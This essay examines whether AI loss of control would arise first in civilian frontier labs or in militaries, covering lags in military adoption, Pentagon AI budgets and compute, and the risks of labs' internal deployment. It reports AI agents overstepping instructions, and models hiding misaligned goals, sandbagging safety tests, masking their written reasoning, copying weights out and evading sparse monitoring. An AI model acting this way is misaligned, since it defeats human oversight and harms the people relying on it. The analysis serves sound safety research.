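# Civilian AI labs and militaries: where dangerous AI capability first exists

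## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Private companies lead the development of artificial intelligence, which is unusual for a technology with large military uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) follows the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison in contrasting AI development, which competing companies drive, with the development of nuclear weapons, which governments led. AI companies also use new models for their own work before selling them to customers, including armed forces.

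Some people conclude from that order of events that if humans ever lose control of an AI system, it will happen inside a company, before any armed force has integrated such a system, so the military is a secondary worry. This argument has several steps, any of which could fail while the others hold. It also depends on technical terms that not all researchers use in the same way.

### Models, labs and misalignment

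A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though its own abilities have not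 changed, so a military that runs last year's best model does not have a frontier model.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Worries about losing control of AI centre on agents because a model without tools can affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

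An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. This differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, and from an ordinary malfunction. Developers cannot yet rule out misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misalignment, explains that no lab has a method that reliably produces models with the intended goals. Tests cannot rule out misalignment either, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

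Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as covering only systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them. Under that definition internal deployment ends when the company releases the model, rather than continuing after release. The difference matters little for working out which events came first, because both definitions give the same starting date.

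Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's fuller wording, in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is much broader and covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of this literature never explains what control is, which leaves it unclear what people would lose. A workable middle definition is that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, whether temporarily or permanently.

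### Three degrees of lost control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The paper sorts events into three degrees of loss of control, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

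The mildest is deviation, in which a system departs from human intent and does some harm, but people can easily stop it. For example, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes, and an OpenAI agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one example from the playbook, an AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other. In a published scenario, *CyberChain Reaction*, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports barely function, and although people eventually take the systems offline, recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would.

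Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Eight of their 12 concrete scenarios fall into the bounded category and the other four into the strict one. They argue that deviations should not count as loss of control.

The playbook uses one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so it cannot classify an event that does little economic damage but is hard to reverse. This weakness matters for escape from a lab. If a model copied its own weights to outside servers and then did nothing for a year, the economic damage would be almost nothing at first, but the developers would have lost control of the model in the ordinary sense.

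### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Civilian companies build the most capable AI models.
2. These companies run each new model internally before anyone else has it.
3. Armed forces get the model later.
4. In the interval, a misaligned model could escape human control.
5. The military is therefore a secondary place to worry about loss of control.

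Stix, Pistillo and colleagues come close to asserting the first two premises together. They expect the world's most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and they think a growing number may stay there for their entire service life. They also describe how the fourth premise could come true. A company uses a system for its own AI research without knowing that the system covertly pursues misaligned goals, and the system gathers access and resources undetected. They do not rank the military below the labs. In a footnote to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they allow that companies may merge with government projects and say that most of the same concerns would remain if they did.

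The fourth premise is only that a model *could* escape in the interval, but a model could also escape afterwards. For the conclusion to follow, loss of control must be much more likely during the interval than after it, or so consequential if it happens then that later events hardly matter. The argument also covers only misaligned systems. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues hold that a malfunction without misalignment can also trigger loss of control, and having the capability first does not obviously make such malfunctions more likely in the labs than in a command post.

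### Four dates

The meaning of "later" in the third premise depends on which two events the speaker is comparing. A model's history has at least four relevant dates. The first is the day lab staff begin to use it for real work. The second is public release, when outside customers can use it or, if the lab publishes the weights, download it. The third is availability on a military network, when military staff can open the model on an official system. The fourth is integration into operations, when engineers connect it to military data, tools and decisions.

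Suppose a lab begins to use a new model in January and releases it in March. The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, which the present administration calls the Department of War) makes it available on one of its networks in June, and a command connects it to its planning software in December. These four dates give six different lags, one for each pair.

| From | To | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
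| First internal use | Public release | 2 months | How long the lab has the model before its customers do |
| First internal use | Military availability | 5 months | The lab's lead over military staff |
| First internal use | Military integration | 11 months | The lab's lead over military operations |
| Public release | Military availability | 3 months | How far the military trails the first customers |
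| Public release | Military integration | 9 months | How far operations trail the first customers |
| Military availability | Military integration | 6 months | How long staff have the model before operations depend on it |

Reported lags of three months and eleven months can both be right for this model, depending on which dates are used. For this argument, the lag has to be measured from first internal use, since a misaligned model can do harm from that day. The end date depends on the danger in question. It is the date the model becomes available to the military if the fear is that an officer will act on a chatbot's bad advice, and the date it is integrated into military networks if the fear is that the system itself will act through them.

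Integration comes in degrees. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how military AI has grown from narrow computer-vision tools into systems that help combine data, select targets and plan. A contract's date does not mark any of the four events. In July 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to prototype frontier AI for national security, but the announcement does not show when soldiers could use a model or what the model could access.

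The four dates can also fall in a different order from the example. A lab can give a model to a government customer before the public sees it, or keep it for itself, in which case the military lag has no end date. Soldiers can also bypass official channels. In *AI on the Frontline*, Sarah Kreps (2025) distinguishes four routes by which AI reaches armed forces: programmes that senior leaders sponsor, trials during exercises, rapid updates in a war zone, and "shadow" adoption, in which units use commercial or open-source tools without formal procurement. An analyst who drafts an intelligence summary with a public chatbot has the model on the day of its public release, regardless of when it reaches the official network.

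Kreps also argues that the delay between a technology and its military use has shrunk from years to months. She measures the delay from when a capability becomes technically feasible and includes many kinds of AI, such as drone coordination and air defence, so it is not comparable with any row of the table.

A lag also does not measure the difference in capability at a given moment. In the invented example, operations in December depend on a model that the lab first used in January, and by December the lab may be working with its successor. A military could receive every model a lab makes and still never operate the current frontier model.

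### Weaker brakes

Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks the common picture of armed forces adopting software slowly, behind layers of procurement rules, is wrong for AI. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) responds to a view that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made prominent, that AI is a "normal" technology. On this view, AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious, regulators get in the way and new systems are hard to fit into old routines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the military as an exception, and Sullivan sets out why.

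His first reason is incentives. Even small advantages matter in war, and commanders prepare for the worst an adversary might do. The Pentagon's AI strategy treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned systems, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a resource review. The second reason is that other people suffer the consequences of mistakes. The Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025, and taxpayers will cover whatever comes to nothing. On the battlefield, the consequences fall on civilians. With the help of AI tools, Israel's forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, and outsiders cannot establish how accurate those tools were. The third reason is secrecy. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, but classification hides a targeting system's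 comparable errors from anyone who might correct them.

Sullivan compares armed forces with hospitals, employers and other ordinary users of AI, and his comparison supports the claim that armed forces adopt AI faster. The argument about the labs needs a comparison with labs, because a lab can use its own model from the first day and no customer can be quicker. His essay therefore bears mainly on how short the interval in the third premise might become, and on what happens once the military has a model. Some of the constraints he finds missing in the military are weak in the labs too. Pistillo and colleagues describe companies under competitive pressure to hand more of their research to AI agents, with little outside scrutiny.

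### Evidence for and against each premise

The first premise depends on who pays for the largest training runs and who employs the people capable of them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) offers some support by quoting the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts that advises the Pentagon. The board observed that, for the first time in recent history, neither the department nor its traditional contractors control advances in computing and AI or have favourable access to them. Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with the AI companies to build on their models. The premise would be much weaker if a secret government model at the frontier were discovered, if a state directed a lab so closely that "civilian" no longer described it, or if some particular dangerous capability,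 for example in cyber operations, appeared first in classified work.

Checking the second premise requires dated records of when lab staff began using a model and when anyone outside received it. Pistillo and colleagues report that labs publicly acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally, and that these agents are the real frontier of capability. Most such information comes from the companies, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that outsiders know little about systems in internal use. A case in which a government agency began using a model on the same day as the lab, or earlier, would count against the premise.

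Read literally, the third premise would be true even if the military were only one day behind. But the argument works only if the lag is long enough for something to go wrong. The relevant evidence is therefore how long the lag lasts for each model, counted from first internal use, compared with how quickly control could be lost. Same-week access on classified networks would weaken the premise, as would widespread use of models whose weights anyone can download.

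The strongest support for the fourth premise would be a documented case in which people lost control of a model inside a lab before any military had it. Pistillo and colleagues believe that 2026 supplied several, and describe a series of bounded incidents that all began in internal deployment. Whether those incidents count as loss of control is open to dispute, given the playbook's $1.4 billion threshold. Evidence about timing could weaken the premise even if every dangerous model began in a lab. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues warn that loss of control can happen gradually, so it may be hard to say when it occurred, and harder still to predict. A model might acquire the wrong goals in training, behave well for its developers and act on those goals only after a military had connected it to something valuable. The loss of control would then happen in military use, although its cause arose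 in a civilian lab.

Dates alone cannot establish the conclusion, because a later event can be worse than an earlier one. The playbook lists both the military and AI research among the settings where a malfunction would have especially severe consequences, and two of its 12 concrete scenarios have a military context.

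## Could a military build a frontier model itself?

The claim that civilian companies build the most capable models would be wrong if a military could train one of its own. The United States is the best test case, because its military has the largest budget in the world and most frontier labs are American. To train a frontier model, an organisation needs money, tens of thousands of specialised chips working as one machine, and people who know how to run them. The Pentagon could probably find the money, but public evidence suggests that it is far behind the companies on chips and people.

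### What the money buys

The Pentagon first reported spending on autonomy as a separate category in its request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), which included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to a senior official cited in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. About 90 percent of this was for vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. The money was spread across 348 budget lines rather than concentrated in a single programme (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*).

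The fiscal 2027 request is much larger and includes a separate figure for AI. The Pentagon asks for $58.5 billion for AI in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*. That covers computing infrastructure, a platform to connect the department's data, the Maven Smart System (software that helps commanders make decisions) and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models. The largest item appears to be the $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, mostly government-owned computing sites, listed in the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

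The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a separate request of $53.6 billion for drones and another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The categories are loose, and the overview book lists the same $20.6 billion under defence against drones. Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion would protect bases and other sites from them, and $13.5 billion would pay for logistics. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together.

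US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

| Spending | Amount | What it includes | Status |
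|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles | Request |
| Pentagon drones and autonomy, fiscal 2027 | $74.2 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, some control software | Request |
| Pentagon AI, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Data centres, data platforms, Maven, access to commercial models | Request |
| US private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Investors' money in AI companies of all kinds | Invested |
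| Capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $725 billion | Data centres, chips and other equipment for all their businesses | Planned |

These sums are not directly comparable. Autonomy spending includes drone airframes, which don't help train a language model. Much of the companies' capital spending pays for capacity to serve customers, including ordinary cloud computing and advertising, and Amazon's share includes warehouses. The two private figures also overlap, because when investors put money into a lab and the lab rents computers from Microsoft, the same dollars can support spending in both rows.

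The cost of developing one frontier model is a better yardstick. The *International AI Safety Report* put it at hundreds of millions of dollars, which the Pentagon could pay many times over. A lab spends more than that, because it runs many experiments before it trains the model it releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, mostly for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Even $7 billion is about an eighth of the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2027.

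It is uncertain whether Congress will grant that request. The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and the $53.6 billion for drones are part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported that Congress had not approved the package as of mid-October 2026. The House had allowed for $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled. Pentagon officials acknowledged they might have to defer some priorities until fiscal 2028. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that the government was running on stopgap funding at the time.

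The Senate Appropriations Committee has offered to move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. Its bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The speed of the planned growth is another reason for doubt. Funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

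Money that Congress does grant may not reach AI. Most AI software for military headquarters is funded from operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. The White House's emergency request of $87.6 billion in June 2026 contained no dedicated money for such software. Lackey discloses that he works for Onebrief, which sells it. The article is about buying software, but it suggests that a large headline figure for AI is a poor guide to what the Pentagon can do.

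### Who owns the largest computers

Companies own the largest AI computing sites. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Electrical power is a useful measure because it limits how many chips a site can run, and companies do not always publish chip counts.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 megawatts. It took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2024. The Energy Department built it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States stopped testing with explosions in 1992. The ranking measures speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations need. AI training uses lower precision, so a high rank does not make a machine competitive for AI.

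A rough calculation gives a sense of the gap. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. El Capitan has about 44,000 accelerators, the chips that do most of the work, and together they can perform about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ low-precision operations a second at their theoretical peak. Training runs usually achieve well below the peak. At a third of it, the time needed would be

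5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 13 months, during which the machine could do no weapons work. By the end, the labs would have moved on to larger models.

The Energy Department's newer machines would be much faster. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. On the same assumptions, the laboratory could use Solstice to complete a training run the size of that for Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, in about ten weeks if it kept other users off the machine.

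The government plans to use it for scientific research instead. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train scientific models and build AI agents for research. The department signed agreements to collaborate on the mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. So far the department has relied on AI companies for general-purpose models. For example, Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, installed an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer in 2025.

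The Pentagon's own computing is weaker. Its budget documents describe "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips that different offices bought as the need arose. The proposed remedy is the AI Arsenal, a set of hardened data centres for secret work with the newest chips and AI supercomputers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts the cost at $29.5 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a much smaller figure for one budget line and notes that all of it depends on reconciliation. These amounts probably overlap with the $46.0 billion, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

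If Congress granted the full $46.0 billion, the Pentagon could afford a site close to the present frontier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, chips included. At that price the money would buy roughly 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2. But the request also covers sites that contractors own and operate, regional centres near military commands in the United States and abroad, and small computers in containers for use in the field.

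Under the request, the regional centres are to support "a strategic training core". This phrase could mean training a frontier model from scratch, or the much cheaper work of adapting an existing model to military data. The overview book better supports the second reading, since it promises staff "the latest models from the top American frontier AI labs".

### People

Very few people have trained a model at the frontier, and nearly all of them work for companies. Since about 2023 most American labs have kept the details of their training methods secret. Some Chinese companies publish more, so a capable government team could learn enough to follow a year or two behind. Catching up would require people who have already dealt with the failures that occur when tens of thousands of chips run one job for months.

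The government cannot easily hire leading AI researchers. Federal pay rules limit most civil servants to a little under $200,000 a year. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people received offers that large. The contractors that run the national laboratories can pay more than the civil service, but not that much. Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they think matters, as mathematicians have long done at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. An agency could recruit a good small team this way, but it would find it much harder to replace the thousands of people a leading lab employs.

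The Pentagon has experience fitting other people's software to military work, which is a different skill from building a frontier model. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the Pentagon's AI office, which Plumb once led, developed a system to connect military commands. The office produced a minimal working version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from its senior leadership into its research arm. Plumb and Horowitz, both former Pentagon officials, warn that the move will slow AI adoption at a time when the department's workforce is shrinking. They think the contest with China depends on adoption, and they want the military to use adapted versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

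### When the state came first

Several earlier technologies of comparable military importance began in government programs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its height and paid for its own factories and towns. No company had a commercial reason to enrich uranium on that scale. The Pentagon's research agency funded the first stealth aircraft in the 1970s, and the Air Force flew the F-117 attack aircraft for years before acknowledging it in 1988. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117, but the government was the only lawful customer for it and controlled who knew about it.

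By contrast, the British intelligence agency GCHQ was the first to discover public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis worked out around 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Academics in the United States discovered the same ideas independently a few years later. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

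Companies could sell large AI models to hundreds of millions of people, so they had reason to spend far more on them than any defence ministry had asked for. Governments paid for much of the early research, but not for the expensive last step of running the same methods on vastly more chips.

### Could a secret model already exist?

GCHQ's 24 years of silence are a fair reason to doubt any argument based on public information. The United States publishes only the totals of its intelligence budgets, which together exceed $100 billion a year. The fiscal 2027 request also includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", the details of which are secret. The $2.4 billion would be enough to train a model, but not to build a computing site on the scale of Colossus 2.

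To reach today's frontier from scratch, a secret project would need a site with hundreds of megawatts of power. Epoch AI finds such sites with satellite images, construction permits and other public records. A new site would be hard to hide for long because it needs large buildings, cooling equipment and either a major grid connection or its own power station. But trackers could mistake it for a commercial site, since they can't see what the computers are doing.

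A smaller project could escape notice. The NSA's data centre in Utah has been in public view for more than a decade, yet outsiders do not know what runs inside it. Press reports put its power at 65 megawatts, enough for about 32,000 to 43,000 modern chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. On the assumptions used above for El Capitan, those chips would complete a training run of Grok 4's size in five to seven months. They might cost one or two billion dollars, which a secret budget could absorb. It is therefore physically possible to train a hidden model that matches the frontier of 2025. Matching the frontier of late 2026 would be harder, because the labs have much larger sites and keep running new experiments on them.

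Hiring might expose the project sooner than its power use would. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a hundred well-known AI researchers left their labs for unexplained government jobs, their former colleagues would notice. An agency could reduce this risk by training its own people or hiring little-known researchers.

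A secret project might also have found a more efficient training method and so need fewer chips. The GCHQ precedent supports this possibility, because Ellis and Cocks needed no special equipment. But few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1970, whereas many thousands of researchers in companies and universities now look for better ways to train models. A secret advantage could exist, but it would probably not last as long as GCHQ's did.

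The Pentagon's purchases are weak evidence about whether it has a secret frontier model. It gives its staff commercial models and publicly complains that its chips are scattered, which suggests it has nothing better. But a secret model would be available only to people with the right clearance, and the rest of the department would still buy commercial ones. A secret general-purpose model clearly ahead of the labs' models is unlikely, but a somewhat older one, or a secret version of a lab's own model adapted to intelligence work, is much more plausible.

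### Taking company compute

The government could also take over computers that companies have already built. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill certain government orders ahead of its other work. Cowan, a critic of the spread of data centres, explains in *The Soldier’s Servant* that the strongest priority, which the Pentagon calls a DX rating, puts an order ahead of all of a supplier's other orders. He adds that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended both a DX rating for AI and a state-run programme to develop artificial general intelligence.

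With such an order, the Pentagon might obtain chips from Nvidia's production or time on a lab's cluster. Lawyers would argue over how far the act reaches, but computing capacity would no longer be the main obstacle. The Pentagon would still be short of people, and the government can order a company to deliver goods more easily than it can make researchers work, since they are free to resign. In practice, it would have to ask the lab's engineers to train the model in the lab's data centre. Those engineers would also be the first to test it, so the model would still exist inside a company first, although a government official might decide what happened to it next.

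The government could change this by putting its own staff in charge and barring the company from using the resulting model. It would then have its own frontier model, but this would disrupt the companies that the rest of its AI strategy depends on. The budget request suggests a milder arrangement, in which the Pentagon pays for capacity that contractors own and operate, and rents commercial capacity when it needs more.

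Obtaining a finished model from a lab, by compulsion or under agreements like the 2025 contracts, would be faster for a military than training one. Running a model for a limited number of users takes far less computing power than training it, so the Pentagon could run one on the clusters it already has. The lab would have used the model before the military did.

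## What do the labs do with their models before anyone else has them?

The few dates that labs have made public show that they keep new models to themselves for weeks to months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects the best-known cases. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch in March 2023. The full internal period for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is unknown. OpenAI disclosed only that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access for three weeks before release, and staff may have had the model for much longer.

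Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review that included checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It planned no general release because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

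Anthropic has kept its newer models internal for longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. All three were still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months after Model 2 finished training. Delaney and colleagues thought the time labs keep models internal before release had shortened since GPT-4, but these models suggest that it can lengthen again.

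### What the models do inside the company

Labs use their new models to write software and run experiments for building the next ones. They also use the models for work that no customer could buy. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company ran about 10,000 coordinated agents on the problem for 88 hours. The model was still unreleased a month later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

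Pistillo and colleagues gathered the figures below, all of which come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 30,000 (August 2026) | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time |
| Anthropic | More than 90% (November 2026) | Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
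| OpenAI | 5.7 (November 2026) | Workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation |

The 26% figure is based on a scale of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, which Anthropic calls "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its AI research and development at level 3 or above and reports no full autonomy in the work it measured.

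These figures measure different things, and none of them shows how much faster the research goes. An engineer who directs an agent closely adds to the share of code that Claude wrote, but not to the share of work that Claude leads. OpenAI's ratio would rise if the company started more agents, even if they achieved nothing. Anthropic used its own models to assign the levels, according to its September 2026 post on the subject.

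The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the staff estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and there is good reason to distrust them. In May, METR (2026) had judged a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

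### Why an internal model could be more dangerous than a released one

Delaney and colleagues use a scheme from criminal investigations. A model can do deliberate harm only if it has the means, motive and opportunity, so a lab can argue that a model is safe by showing that at least one is missing.

A lab's newest model usually has the greatest ability to do harm. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters on the public product. A model with harmful aims would also need to hide them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software checks it for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and act as before. Delaney and colleagues count at least two occasions when Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning. The mistakes affected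 Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said it was uncertain how much they had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

A model has the same motives before its release as after, but people know less about them beforehand. When staff start using a model, the lab may have run only a day of safety checks, and even thorough tests can miss misaligned motives. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish deployed models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

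Internal use differs from ordinary use mainly in what the model can access. A customer's agent can usually reach that customer's files, while a lab's own agent may work on the code that trains the next model, the systems that hold the weights, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe and the security tools that monitor the agent itself. A misaligned model with that access could tamper with its successor's training or copy its weights to a computer outside the company. Customers and independent researchers look for faults after a model's release, but hardly anyone outside the company can do so before then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start "small rogue deployments", meaning copies that run without permission.

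Delaney and colleagues worry about employees who misuse an internal model or steal its weights, perhaps for a foreign government. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. If an employee stole the weights, a foreign army could have the model before the lab's customers did.

Releasing a model brings risks that internal use lacks, because many more people can try to misuse it and many more systems depend on it. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask labs to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already on the market. A model slightly better than its public predecessor, with the same filters and little access to the lab's systems, would easily meet this standard. Their argument that internal use is itself a dangerous deployment is strongest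 when a lab has made a large jump in capability, loosened the safeguards and given the model deep access to its systems. Labs that use their best model for AI research have commercial reasons to seek large jumps in capability and to give the model deep access.

Delaney and colleagues also expect some safety arguments to stay valid longer than others. A lab can say today that its model lacks the skill to do serious harm unnoticed, but that will stop being true as models improve. Restrictions on access may hold for longer if the lab keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. Eventually a lab would have to rely on its model not being inclined to do harm, which is the hardest of these claims to test.

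### Handing over the research

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean labs delegating AI research to their agents until no person remains involved. They divide it into execution, review and decisions, and labs have delegated execution the most. Agents write most of the code, generate and filter training data, and supply some of the reward signals that teach a model which answers are good.

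Competition pushes the labs to remove more human steps. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session, a faster model could save at most the two hours of work, while removing the person could save the eight hours of waiting. As agents get faster, human steps take up more of the total time, and a lab that keeps them falls further behind one that does not.

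Labs have already delegated most safety review to software. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or at most 0.0001%. OpenAI's reports imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's numbers cover only its most-used internal platform. Both companies' figures count only dedicated safety review, and engineers also see some of the work of the agents they direct.

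A tiny share is not alarming, because software has already picked out the most suspicious cases for reviewers, much as banks check card payments for fraud. The danger is that the software will miss something, especially if the monitors are AI models with the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Apollo has tested both companies' monitors by planting faults for them to find, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Reviewers could also fall behind. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take about two years to clear, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

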